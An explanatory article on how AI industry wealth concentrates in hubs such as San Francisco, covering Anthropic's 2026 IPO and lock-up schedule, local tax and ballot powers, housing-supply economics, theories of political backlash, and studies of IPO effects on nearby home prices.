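# Geographic concentration of AI wealth and local political backlash against the industry

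## Where AI companies, their wealth and their data centers are

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are headquartered in a few metropolitan areas, above all San Francisco. Many of their employees live nearby and own company shares, so when the industry's value rises, a few neighbourhoods quickly become much richer. The computers that train and run the systems are mostly elsewhere, in places with spare land and electricity. Residents of both kinds of place have organised against the industry, but it is unclear whether their opposition can change AI law or what the companies do.

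An *AI hub* is a metropolitan area where AI companies have their headquarters, staff and shareholders. A *host community* is a place that has AI data centers (large buildings full of specialised computers) but few of the industry's well-paid jobs or shareholders. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Local backlash* means organised public opposition to an industry in one place, through protest, votes, lawsuits or local rules.

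People oppose the AI industry for at least three separate reasons. A tenant in San Francisco may resent tech money for raising rents, a homeowner in Virginia may object to a data center nearby, and people anywhere may fear that AI systems will escape human control. These people may join the same protest, but they want different things, and meeting one demand doesn't meet the others. A tax on share wealth, for example, doesn't make AI models safer.

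### How concentrated the work is

The standard map of the American industry comes from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area had 13% of all US job postings that mention AI skills. About 2% of Americans live there. According to the full Brookings study, the 30 leading metropolitan areas together had 67% of postings, so the 28 outside the Bay Area averaged less than 2% each.

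Brookings tried to assess how ready each region is to benefit from AI, using 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption by businesses. It scaled each metro's results from zero to one against the best performer, then grouped 195 metros with similar profiles into six tiers. Only San Francisco and San Jose made the top tier, "Superstars". The rest were 28 "Star Hubs", 14 "Emerging Centers", 29 "Focused Movers", 79 "Nascent Adopters" and 43 others that lagged on several counts. Brookings had reported much the same pattern in 2021. In 2025 it saw generative AI beginning to spread activity to more metros, though only modestly.

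Job postings are a rough guide to where AI wealth is. A posting for a machine learning specialist at an Ohio hospital counts the same as one at a frontier lab, but the hospital's recruit will not get shares in a trillion-dollar company. The 13% therefore probably understates how concentrated the wealth is. Headquarters show the concentration more clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI are both in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia are within about an hour's drive, in Silicon Valley. Private investment has gone to the same places. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

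If AI behaves like earlier technologies, the work will eventually spread to other places, but slowly. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, 2025) searched patents, job advertisements and company earnings calls for phrases tied to new technologies, then tracked where firms hired people to work on them. Two places, Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities in the north-eastern US, had produced 56% of the technologies with the largest economic impact. Hiring spread as each technology matured, but took around 50 years to disperse fully. High-skill jobs, which are the ones that come with shares, spread slowest and stayed concentrated for decades where the technology began.

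*The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) adds a possible reason. It models how long each city takes to adopt a new programming skill after the skill's breakthrough elsewhere. In the model, a city's chance of adopting the skill at any moment depends on its distance from the skill's origin, how many related skills its developers already have, its size, and the variety of its software work. Whether Bengaluru adopts a new skill from San Jose depends much more on whether its developers already do related work than on the 14,000 kilometres between the two cities. If AI skills travel this way, they will reach other established software centers first, and a town with a data center but no developers will gain little from having it.

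### How the wealth reaches employees: the Anthropic listing

Technology companies pay many employees partly in equity compensation, meaning shares or share options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually close to the share's value when the option is granted. If the share's value later rises, the employee still pays the fixed price and keeps the difference. Another common form is the restricted stock unit, a promise to give the employee a share after a set time at the company. While the company is private, employees can usually sell only when it arranges a sale for them. An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, gives them a public market in which to sell.

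Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after the largest IPO on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the figure in most reports. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of stock privately at the same price.

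Almost none of this money went to people in San Francisco. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, and existing shareholders who sold in the offering received the remaining $2 billion or so. For employees, the IPO put a market price on shares and options they already held.

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees had about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. Its numbers come from Anthropic's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. At $83 a share, the average option was worth about $80 after subtracting the purchase price, so the options were worth roughly $144 billion and all the equity about $235 billion. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires,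 reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion for the company's roughly 5,300 employees.

Dividing one number by the other gives an average of about $44 million per employee before tax. The average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites one set of estimates in which about 600 people have more than $100 million, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, and nearly every employee has at least $1 million. The seven founders have more than $20 billion each. Anthropic also has offices outside California, so some of the money belongs to households in New York, Seattle or London.

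All of this wealth rises and falls with the share price. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and closed the second at $88.30. Over those two days, the employees' 2.9 billion options and shares lost about $67 billion in paper value.

### When employees can sell

Most holders could not have sold at any of those prices because of a lock-up, a period after an IPO when employees and early investors may not sell some or all of their shares. Lock-ups are meant to keep heavy selling from driving down the price. Many companies use a single lock-up of about six months, but Anthropic chose a staggered release. The dates below are from the prospectus, the legal document that describes the offering to investors, as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Class A shares are ordinary voting shares. Class N shares carry almost no votes, and most belong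 to Anthropic's business partners.

| Date | Shares that holders may begin to sell | Holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million | current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million | holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | holders of Class A and Class N shares |
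| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | further locked-up holders |

Further releases follow over the next year, until insiders can sell every share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the first release was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up shares. So in early December 2026, insiders still couldn't sell at least 90% of those shares. The shares they could sell were worth at most $28 billion at the second day's closing price, and nobody outside the company knows how many they sold.

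Employees spending their proceeds from the IPO cannot have caused San Francisco rents to rise before 19 November. Salaries, earlier private share sales and the expectation of future wealth could all have pushed rents up, and the city's housing and budget records are the place to look for evidence of those effects.

### What the company is worth, and who controls it

News reports differ widely on Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of public trading. Cameron put it at $1.27 trillion, Bhuiyan (2026) put it slightly higher in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at about $1.75 trillion. All three used the same share price.

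The two valuations use different share counts. The prospectus puts the total at about 13.4 billion shares after the offering, the private sale and the banks' extra purchase, which comes to $1.3 trillion at $97.17 each. A value of $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, a "fully diluted" count that includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example when employees exercise options. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found the same split a week before the listing, when a single price range produced headlines from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The lower count is right for the company as it stands, but the higher one is better for measuring employees' claim on the company because so much of that claim is in options, which account for 2.9 billion of the 18 billion shares, or about a sixth.

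Most of Anthropic belongs to people other than its staff. Class N stock alone makes up about 42% of existing shares, and large companies with shareholders all over the world hold much of it. The most concentrated part of the wealth belongs to a few thousand people in San Francisco, but most of it is elsewhere.

Control is even more concentrated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Employees get a class of stock with voting rights on a few limited questions. Critics who bought shares would need the support of the founders or the trustees to change Anthropic's conduct by voting.

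OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *AI*, a personal newsletter (Parekh, 2026), reported that OpenAI had filed for an offering by June 2026, as had Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which listed that month. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, San Francisco will have a second large group of shareholders newly able to sell their stock while Anthropic's lock-ups are expiring or soon after.

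### Where the computers are

A frontier lab's biggest expense is computing. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* puts Anthropic's infrastructure spending commitments at nearly $901 billion, several times the value of its employees' equity. Much of the industry's infrastructure spending goes to data centers far from San Francisco. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster, and the labs have built very large sites around Abilene, Texas, and Memphis, Tennessee.

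A data center brings construction work to its host community, along with property tax revenue unless local officials have waived the tax. Once running, it employs few people for its size, and the engineers who use it can be a thousand miles away. Its neighbors live with the noise, the power lines and the demand for water and electricity, and disputes over these have broken out across the country.

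### Who can tax and regulate what

Angry residents usually go first to their local government, which in the United States has less power over an AI company than the state or federal government does.

California law forbids cities to tax income. (New York City has an income tax only because New York State allows one.) When an Anthropic employee exercises options and makes $10 million, the federal government and California both tax the gain, and San Francisco gets nothing directly. The city can tax businesses, the sale of buildings and, within limits that the state's voters set in 1978, property. Its main business tax is a gross receipts tax, which applies to revenue whether or not the company makes a profit, so it covers AI companies that a tax on profit can miss. Anthropic, for example, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but reported a net loss of $104 billion, most of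 it from the accounting treatment of its convertible notes (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). San Francisco may tax only the part of a company's revenue that its rules assign to the city.

Cities also control land use, which gives a host community real leverage over a proposed data center and gives San Francisco some over housing. They can set rules for their own departments too, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it barred its police and other departments from using facial recognition. But a city has almost no practical way to control how a lab trains or tests a model, and state law overrides conflicting city ordinances.

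States can do much more than cities. California taxes personal income, including gains on shares, at rates up to 13.3%, so its revenue rises and falls with the stock market. It can regulate how companies do business within its borders, including how AI developers test and report on their models. It can also overrule its cities, as it has done by limiting local rent control since 1995 and forcing cities to plan for more housing. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's.

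Congress can in turn preempt state laws, including those that San Franciscans get passed in Sacramento, the state capital. It also taxes income, profits and capital gains nationwide, and federal agencies regulate share offerings, trade between states and exports of advanced chips.

### How California ballot measures work

Californians can also vote directly on proposed laws, called ballot measures. Legislators can put a measure on the ballot, and so can anyone who collects enough signatures. For the 2026 statewide ballot, a new statute needed about 547,000 valid signatures (5% of the votes cast in the previous election for governor), and an amendment to the state constitution needed about 875,000 (8%). A measure passes with a simple majority. Citizens can also petition to force a vote on a law the legislature has just passed, which suspends the law until the election. Cities have similar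 procedures with lower signature counts.

Two features make ballot initiatives attractive to people who want to tax a rich industry. First, raising a state tax takes two-thirds of both houses of the legislature but only a simple majority of voters. Similarly, going into the November 2026 election, a city tax earmarked for a particular purpose needed two-thirds of the vote if city officials proposed it, but only a simple majority if it came from a citizens' petition. Second, legislators cannot amend or repeal a statute passed by initiative unless the measure allows it.

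In California, threatening a ballot initiative can work as well as passing one. Since 2014, sponsors have been able to withdraw an initiative after gathering the signatures, so they can offer to drop it if legislators pass a bill. The state's 2018 consumer privacy law came from such a deal. Companies can sponsor initiatives too, and they have more money for signature gatherers and advertising. Uber, Lyft and other app companies wrote and paid for the 2020 measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors.

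State measures have numbers and San Francisco's have letters, and both get reused, so "Proposition C" means nothing without a year.

### A hub outside California

Much of this is particular to California. London is home to Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, but Google bought the company in 2014, long before the present boom. Its London staff receive shares in Google's parent company, which has traded publicly since 2004, so they can sell the shares as they receive them, and a stock market listing won't make thousands of them millionaires at once. Most of the gain in the lab's value since the purchase has gone to the parent company's shareholders around the world.

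Londoners who object to the industry also have fewer options. Neither the mayor nor the boroughs can create a tax on income, payroll or company revenue, because Parliament reserves those powers, and residents cannot write a law and put it to a vote. They can fight a planning application or lobby the national government. San Francisco has both a sudden, visible concentration of new wealth and an easy legal way to vote on it, a combination few other AI hubs share.

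## Theories of when concentrated wealth causes backlash

AI companies could rent offices and hire staff for less almost anywhere outside San Francisco. Many stay because they gain more from being close together than they would save by moving. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why firms in the same trade locate near each other, and economists still use them.

Employers and specialised workers find each other more easily in a cluster. An engineer can leave one San Francisco lab for another without moving, and California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A cluster also supports suppliers that would lack customers elsewhere, such as law firms that understand share options and investors who can judge a technical pitch. Knowledge spreads as people talk and change jobs; former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic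 in the same city.

Each company that arrives makes the place more useful to the next one. It also brings well-paid employees who need somewhere to live.

### Why the same demand raises prices more in some cities

How far their money pushes up prices depends on the elasticities of housing supply and demand. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which the amount of housing people want falls when prices rise by 1%, as some take a roommate, rent a smaller place or leave.

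The standard model, which Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, set out in order to test it, starts with builders. Leaving aside changes in building costs and the like, growth in the housing stock equals the supply elasticity times the price rise. Growth in the housing people want equals the demand shift (how much more they would want if prices stayed put) minus the demand elasticity times the price rise. Prices settle where the two are equal, which gives:

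**percentage price change = percentage demand shift / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)**

In a hypothetical city with a housing supply elasticity of 0.3 and a demand elasticity of 0.7, a 10% rise in demand raises prices by 10 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 10%, and the housing stock grows 3%. In a city where builders respond more freely, with a supply elasticity of 2.0, the same rise in demand raises prices by 10 / (2.0 + 0.7), or 3.7%, and the stock grows 7.4%.

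Saiz (2010) estimated housing supply elasticities for American metropolitan areas, using satellite data on land that builders can't use and a survey of local building rules. The table uses some of those estimates in the formula. The 10% demand shift and the demand elasticity of 0.7 are still invented.

| Metropolitan area | Estimated supply elasticity | Price rise | Growth in homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
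| San Francisco | 0.66 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| San Jose | 0.76 | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Seattle | 0.88 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Stockton, California | 2.07 | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Atlanta | 2.55 | 3.1% | 7.8% |

By these numbers, a boom raises housing prices more than twice as much in San Francisco as in Atlanta. Housing supply in San Jose and Oakland (0.70) is nearly as constrained as in San Francisco, so a household that can't afford the city gets little relief by moving to either one. Stockton adds housing more readily, but it is about 80 miles away by road.

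Water and steep hills explain much of the difference. In a metro of a million people with average building rules, Saiz found that raising the share of unusable land from 9% to 38% cut the elasticity of housing supply from 2.45 to 1.25. Moving from fairly loose to fairly strict rules had a smaller effect, cutting it from 1.76 to 1.38. But the rules were partly a result of high prices. Growing cities with little usable land tended to adopt strict rules, while Charleston, West Virginia, which was also short of usable land but had long been in decline, had not. One explanation is that owners of expensive homes have more to lose from new building nearby and vote to limit it. A boom can therefore lead to stricter rules, which make housing more expensive in the next boom.

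In *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2018) describe the Bay Area as a place where higher productivity now mainly raises house prices and adds few homes or workers. The Bay Area may be becoming less unusual, as Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) report that Miami and Phoenix no longer look much different from Los Angeles in how intensively they build.

Louie and colleagues reject the standard explanation of why cities differ. They compared metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020 and found that income growth predicted the same growth in housing prices and quantity whether a city's measured supply elasticity was high or low. The result also held for rents, four measures of supply constraints, data back to 1980, and the jump in housing demand that came with remote work. They estimate that the supply elasticity is about one everywhere. Salim Furth, a housing researcher,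 objected that a city's income growth depends on how much it builds, and that very large cities are the ones that matter. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and colleagues reply that the first objection is incorrect because prices and quantities still move together along the supply curve, whatever caused demand to change. In the 2026 revision of their original paper, they suggest that the standard view goes wrong by treating housing as a count of homes, when demand for better homes can shift separately.

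The dispute is still open, but it concerns differences between cities. With a supply elasticity of one, the hypothetical 10% shift would still raise San Francisco's prices by 5.9%. The paper also describes it as almost certain that geography and rules limit building at the neighbourhood scale. No city can build much in the months after a stock market listing, so a sudden rush of money should raise prices first and bring new homes years later, if at all.

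The dispute does affect whom residents should blame. If the standard view is right, San Francisco's building rules and the new money are both responsible for high housing costs. But loosening the rules may do little for affordability if Louie and colleagues are right, and a tenant who blames rising incomes then has a better case.

### The renter and the homeowner

In another invented example, a renter earns $80,000 a year and spends 35% of it, or $28,000, on rent. A 20% rent increase costs the renter another $5,600, or 7% of income. If the boom also raises the renter's pay by 3%, or $2,400, the net loss is $3,200, about 4% of income before tax. The renter would need a 7% raise to break even, and a teacher or a cook has no particular reason to expect that from an AI boom.

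Rent control changes what tenants stand to lose when market rents rise. San Francisco limits yearly increases for sitting tenants in most apartment buildings from before mid-1979, so many tenants would never receive that 20% increase. But state law lets landlords charge new tenants the market rent. As the gap between the controlled rent and the market rent grows, a landlord gains more when a tenant leaves, and the tenant would lose more by moving. Such tenants have reason to fear displacement (leaving a home or neighbourhood because of eviction or rising cost) even while their rent hardly changes.

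Suppose a homeowner on the same street had a house worth $1 million. If house prices also rise 20%, the owner is $200,000 richer. A fixed-rate mortgage payment stays the same, and under California's 1978 property tax limits, the taxable value of the house can rise by at most 2% a year until it changes hands. The owner can borrow against the gain, or sell and move somewhere cheaper. Someone who wants to buy a bigger house nearby gains much less, since that house has gone up too.

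The same boom gives renters and homeowners opposite financial interests. Homeowners may still dislike the crowds or worry that their children will never be able to afford to live nearby, but they have little financial reason to want prices to fall. Most San Francisco residents rent, which makes a housing backlash more likely there than in a suburb where most people own their homes.

### Who speaks up and who leaves

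People who lose money don't always become politically active. Some move away instead, for example to Sacramento. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change things from inside "voice". He argued that easy exit can weaken voice, particularly when the people who would complain most effectively leave first. If the parents who care most about a failing school move their children elsewhere, the school loses its best critics.

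The renters hurt most by an AI boom may move away and no longer vote in the hub. The remaining electorate would then be richer and friendlier to the industry, so a backlash could fade while the harm continues. If Hirschman is right, residents who can vote and have much to lose by leaving, such as rent-controlled tenants, will likely lead the opposition in the meantime. He argues that loyalty has a similar effect, since people attached to a place will fight for it longer before they give up.

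Hirschman originally treated exit as usually easy and voice as hard, because complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. Moving a family to another city is hard too, so there should be more voice over rent than over a bad brand of toothpaste. Hirschman later wrote that he had also underrated voice because the effort it takes can become a benefit, as when people find protesting worthwhile in itself.

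### Why a city might side with the companies anyway

Companies can also leave, and Paul Peterson built a theory of urban politics on that fact in *City Limits* (1981). He thought scholars were wrong to treat cities as small nations, because cities lack a nation's control over borders and currency and can't stop people, businesses or money from leaving. A city therefore tends to choose policies that protect its economy, whatever its internal disagreements.

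Peterson sorted those policies into three kinds. Developmental policies, such as better transport, attract businesses and taxpayers. Allocational policies, such as policing and refuse collection, provide everyday services that residents can argue about freely. Redistributive policies help people who need money by taxing people who can leave, and he expected cities to avoid them. A city that tries to collect another $10 million from a company for rent relief may lose the company and all the tax it was already paying.

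If Peterson was right, San Francisco's officials will court AI companies even when many of their constituents are angry, and exit threats (warnings by companies or taxpayers that they will leave if a government adopts a tax or rule) will often work. The anger may then move to state or national politics. Peterson wrote that issues missing from local politics do not necessarily disappear from national politics. Angry tenants might get further in Sacramento or Washington, because companies and taxpayers can leave San Francisco more easily than California, and California more easily than the United States.

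Tests of Peterson's theory support a weaker version, in which economic constraints limit how much cities redistribute but don't prevent them from doing it. Hajnal and Trounstine (2010), in *Who or What Governs?*, compared spending across many local governments and found that economic constraints were critical, but that politics, institutions and residents' needs also strongly affected how much went to redistribution. *The Local Decision to Tax* (1989) covered 41 large American cities from 1961 to 1986 and found that redistributive politics was an important influence on local taxes.

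Those limits depend on what the city taxes. Glaeser (2012) points out in *Urban Public Finance* that people and capital can leave a city but its real estate can't. Clustering also makes companies less mobile. Suppose an AI company earns $50 million a year more in San Francisco than it would in Austin (an invented figure). It would lose money by leaving over a new annual tax of $20 million, even if it threatened to go, but a $60 million tax would give it a reason to move. Officials don't know how much the company really gains by staying, and the company has an incentive to understate it.

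### Why the companies may organise better than the tenants

Even residents who stay may not campaign for a new law that would benefit them all. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains that in a large group, each person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, and each person benefits whether or not they contributed. Self-interested members therefore leave the work to others, even if everyone agrees on the goal. Small groups can avoid this problem because one member may gain enough to pay for the effort alone.

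A ballot measure that took $20 million a year from each of five companies to save each of 200,000 renters $500 a year would put $100 million a year at stake on each side. Counting only the first year, a company would come out ahead by spending $1 million against the measure if that cut its chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points, which is plausible. A renter would come out ahead by giving $100 to the campaign for it only if that $100 raised the chance by more than 20 points, which is not plausible for a single donation. The companies will therefore fund their campaign well, while most renters will leave the giving to others.

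Olson supported the argument with figures on American lobbies. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, while only 6% of American drivers belonged to the American Automobile Association. He argued that large groups organise mainly when an organisation can compel people to join or offers members something they can't get otherwise, and that the organisation's political power is a by-product. Examples include a tenants' union that gives its members legal help and a labour union that already collects dues and can assign staff to a housing campaign.

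Olson also saw a limit to business power, which people who cite him often leave out. A small industry does best on questions that matter mostly to itself, where it may be the only organised group involved. On questions that divide the whole country, it faces labour unions and other large organisations, and it often loses. Olson noted that American industries had won many tax loopholes, but business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare.

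The frontier labs are few and have a lot at stake, so they should be good at shaping the technical details of an AI bill, such as which models it covers. They should have less influence once the bill becomes a national argument. Olson's reasoning also applies only to interests the labs share, and they don't agree about regulation.

Olson's theory predicts different outcomes for the three kinds of opposition to AI. Neighbours of a proposed data center should organise quickly, because they are few, live close together and may each lose a lot. Renters across a city should find it harder. People worried about AI safety should find it hardest, because the benefit they want would go to everyone on Earth. But many of them act from moral conviction or have wealthy donors, and Olson himself thought his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious groups.

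### Where the predictions conflict

Olson and Hirschman disagree most directly about tenants. Olson would expect a sensible person to avoid spending hours collecting signatures, but if Hirschman's later view is right, many people will enjoy it. The civil rights and environmental movements grew far larger than one would expect from narrow self-interest, which supports Hirschman's view, at least for causes that people see as matters of justice. High rents next to sudden fortunes could easily become such a cause. A campaign in San Francisco would fit Olson's account better if it depended on a few unions for nearly all its money and staff, and Hirschman's if it had thousands of unpaid volunteers.

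Peterson and Olson both expect city governments to favour companies, but for different reasons. In Olson's account, companies win by organising and lobbying. In Peterson's, they may hardly need to, because officials already fear losing the tax revenue. He thought that even supposed local power elites were mostly responding to outside forces they couldn't control. Heavy spending by AI companies on local elections would suggest that they don't trust economic pressure to get them the policies they want.

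Peterson's prediction is less certain where voters can pass taxes by ballot measure, because voters don't have to balance the next budget or deal with companies that threaten to leave, as officials do. In California, a mayor might campaign against a tax on AI wealth that the city's voters then pass. If companies left and revenue fell, Peterson would have been right about the tax's economic effects but wrong to assume that officials decide whether to adopt it.

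### Four links from anger to AI rules

Even if AI wealth raises rents and tenants organise, companies may not change how they build AI. For local backlash to change AI governance, four things must happen: residents suffer harm or feel that they do, they blame AI companies for it, they win something politically, and what they win changes how companies build or release AI. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened (these odds are also invented), all four would happen one time in 16.

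Researchers can start by checking rent records for harm. If rents in San Francisco rose no faster than in similar cities with few AI companies, AI wealth probably didn't cause the increase. Natural experiments, which use an event outside the researchers' control to separate cause from coincidence, offer a stronger test. But people can vote on a harm that economists can't find, so fully ruling out a link between AI wealth and backlash also requires surveys showing that few residents believe the boom has made them worse off.

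Two tenants with the same rent increase may blame different things, such as the landlord, the city's building rules, or tech companies in general. Surveys that let people name the cause in their own words are the best evidence, since asking whether AI companies raise rents leads people towards that answer. If hardly anyone mentions AI companies, or if people mention them only because they fear for their jobs, then anger at local AI wealth isn't driving the opposition. Protest speeches show whom the organisers blame, but organisers may not be typical.

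A political win can be a vote, a bill, or a concession that a company makes to avoid either. This link fails if the industry's opponents lose elections, officials drop proposals after threats to leave, or a court or the state overturns the laws that pass. A win probably has a cause other than AI wealth if similar measures pass by similar margins in cities without an AI industry, or if support within San Francisco is no stronger among the renters under the most pressure.

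The last link, from a political win to a change in how companies build or release AI, fails if residents win only on taxes, housing or land, or if labs test and release their models the same way before and after. It also fails if AI laws pass because of people worried about safety, with no help from the housing campaigns. Indirect effects are harder to rule out. A moratorium on data centers (a temporary ban on approving new ones) could slow a lab's training by limiting its computers, but it would start with anger in a community that hosts data centers, not with anger over rents in San Francisco. A legislator who owes a seat to angry tenants might also later vote for a strict AI law. Crediting the tenants with that vote would require evidence that whoever would have won the seat without their support would not have voted the same way.

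## What natural experiments show about tech wealth and housing

In California, house prices and the number of companies going public have tended to rise together since the 1990s. That doesn't prove that newly rich employees push prices up, because companies list their shares when markets are booming, and a boom makes many other Californians richer too. Companies also tend to choose attractive places for their offices, where homes might have gained value anyway. Economists address these problems with natural experiments, which compare the homes or people that an event should have affected with similar ones that it should not have affected.

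### Homes near a company that goes public

*Cash to Spend* (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2018) used a database of about 6.5 million home sales to study house prices around up to three dates for each of 725 California companies that went public between 1993 and 2017. On the filing date, the company announces its plan to list, and employees learn that their shares will probably soon have a market price. On the listing date, they learn that price. When the lock-up expires, they can sell their shares. A jump in house prices after the first or second date suggests that people buy homes before they can spend their new wealth, while a jump only after the third suggests that they wait for the cash.

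For each date, the economists drew circles of one, five and ten miles around the company's headquarters. They built one price index from sales inside the circle and another from sales elsewhere in the same counties. They adjusted the first for each home's size, age and number of rooms so that a run of large houses wouldn't look like a price rise. They then compared the 90 days before the date with the 90 days after. Roughly speaking, if prices rose 4% inside the circle and 3% outside it, they would attribute the difference of 1 percentage point to the event.

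Home prices near headquarters also tended to rise faster than prices in the rest of the county when no IPO was happening. To measure that difference, the economists repeated the comparison using false IPO dates up to two years before and after the real ones. The last column of the table shows the results with that difference subtracted.

| Event | Price rise within 1 mile | Within 5 miles | Within 10 miles | Within 10 miles, less the usual gain |
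| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Listing | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Lock-up expiry | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% | about zero |

Within a mile or two of headquarters, the estimated gains were about as large for the false dates as for the real ones, so the 3.3% is poor evidence of an IPO effect. The ten-mile results are more believable, and they show that filing and listing together added 1.8%, or $18,000 on a $1 million house.

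Another of the study's checks gives less support to its findings. The economists kept the real filing dates but moved the headquarters to 20 random locations. At ten miles, the average estimated effect of filing was 1.43%, almost as large as the 1.59% at the real headquarters. They treated the 1.43% as insignificant because the results varied so much between locations (the standard deviation was 1.65%), but the same variation makes it hard to be sure that the real headquarters differed from the random locations.

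The published version, *Cash to spend* (2023), uses stronger comparisons and has slightly lower estimates, of 0.7% to 0.9% around the filing and listing dates. One test treats San Francisco Bay as a barrier to commuting, so a home across the water can count as far from a company even if it is close on a map. In that test, the rise after filing lasted, but the rises after listing and lock-up expiry were temporary. The temporary rises make the estimates more plausible, because if every IPO permanently added 1.8% to nearby prices, 40 of them in the same part of Silicon Valley would have doubled prices on their own.

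The sales data cover houses and townhouses but not the large apartment buildings where many San Franciscans live, and they do not include rents. The study is therefore much better evidence about homeowners' gains than about tenants' losses.

### Which homes, and when

*Local Economic Spillover Effects of Stock Market Listings* (Butler, Fauver and Spyridopoulos, 2018) covers the whole United States from 1998 to 2015. It compares ZIP codes (postal districts) near a newly listed company with others in the same county and year that had a similar number of jobs and businesses. To avoid comparing office districts with farmland, it includes only ZIP codes that had at least one IPO between 1990 and 2015.

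Over the next two years, house prices within two miles of the headquarters ZIP code grew 0.31 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have, on top of average growth of 3.2%. For the largest quarter of IPOs, the increase was 0.88 points, and the effect reached as far as five miles. Within two miles, an IPO added about $3,900 to the price of a typical expensive home, worth $590,000, but had no measurable effect on the prices of cheap or mid-priced homes.

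Two further results suggest that employees' wealth was responsible. House prices didn't respond when companies that were already public sold more shares, even though these sales raised about 47% more money than the average IPO. The effect of IPOs was also weaker when private equity funds had owned most of the company, since those funds' investors mostly live elsewhere.

The two teams found different effects when lock-ups expired. Butler and colleagues found that the gap in price growth between expensive homes near and far from headquarters widened by 0.05 percentage points a month after filing, and by another 0.05 after the lock-up expired. If the share price then stayed above the offer price, the gap widened by a further 0.08. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues estimated that lock-up expiry had about zero effect in California, though in the published version the estimate depends on how the shares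 have performed. In an earlier study of Denver, the same team found the largest effect at lock-up expiry. They suggest that Californian banks, used to customers with valuable shares and little cash, lend to them before they can sell. If so, AI employees in San Francisco could bid for houses well before their lock-ups end.

Higher prices for expensive homes don't directly hurt a tenant in a cheap apartment, but Butler and colleagues also found some displacement. They used credit records from 2005 to 2015 to follow people on low incomes who lived in apartments and other multi-unit buildings. After a nearby IPO, these residents were 0.7% to 1.5% more likely to move to a ZIP code with lower incomes or cheaper housing. The effect is small, and the records don't show whether people moved because their rent rose or for another reason, such as a better job.

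### Whether the place as a whole gains jobs

People who get rich also spend money locally. In the same study, credit card spending within five miles of a listing grew faster, by $240 to $640 a year per person. The number of shops, restaurants and builders near the headquarters grew, but the number of businesses that sell to the rest of the country did not.

Cornaggia, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Initial Public Offerings and the Local Economy*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They compared counties where a company filed to go public and completed its IPO with counties where a company filed but withdrew. Since companies withdraw for many reasons, some of them local, the economists used only the part of the difference they could trace to stock market movements in the two months after filing. A market drop in those months can stop an IPO, but it is a poor guide to the county's future.

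By this method, a larger-than-median IPO lowered the county's job growth by 1.15 percentage points a year for five years, compared with what it would have been if the company had stayed private. Newly public companies used their money and fame to expand elsewhere, which explained 40% to 60% of the shortfall in jobs. In the 2023 version, Cornaggia and colleagues put more emphasis on crowding out. A company that is large for its county takes workers and other resources from local firms in the same industry, which also hurts the businesses that serve those firms.

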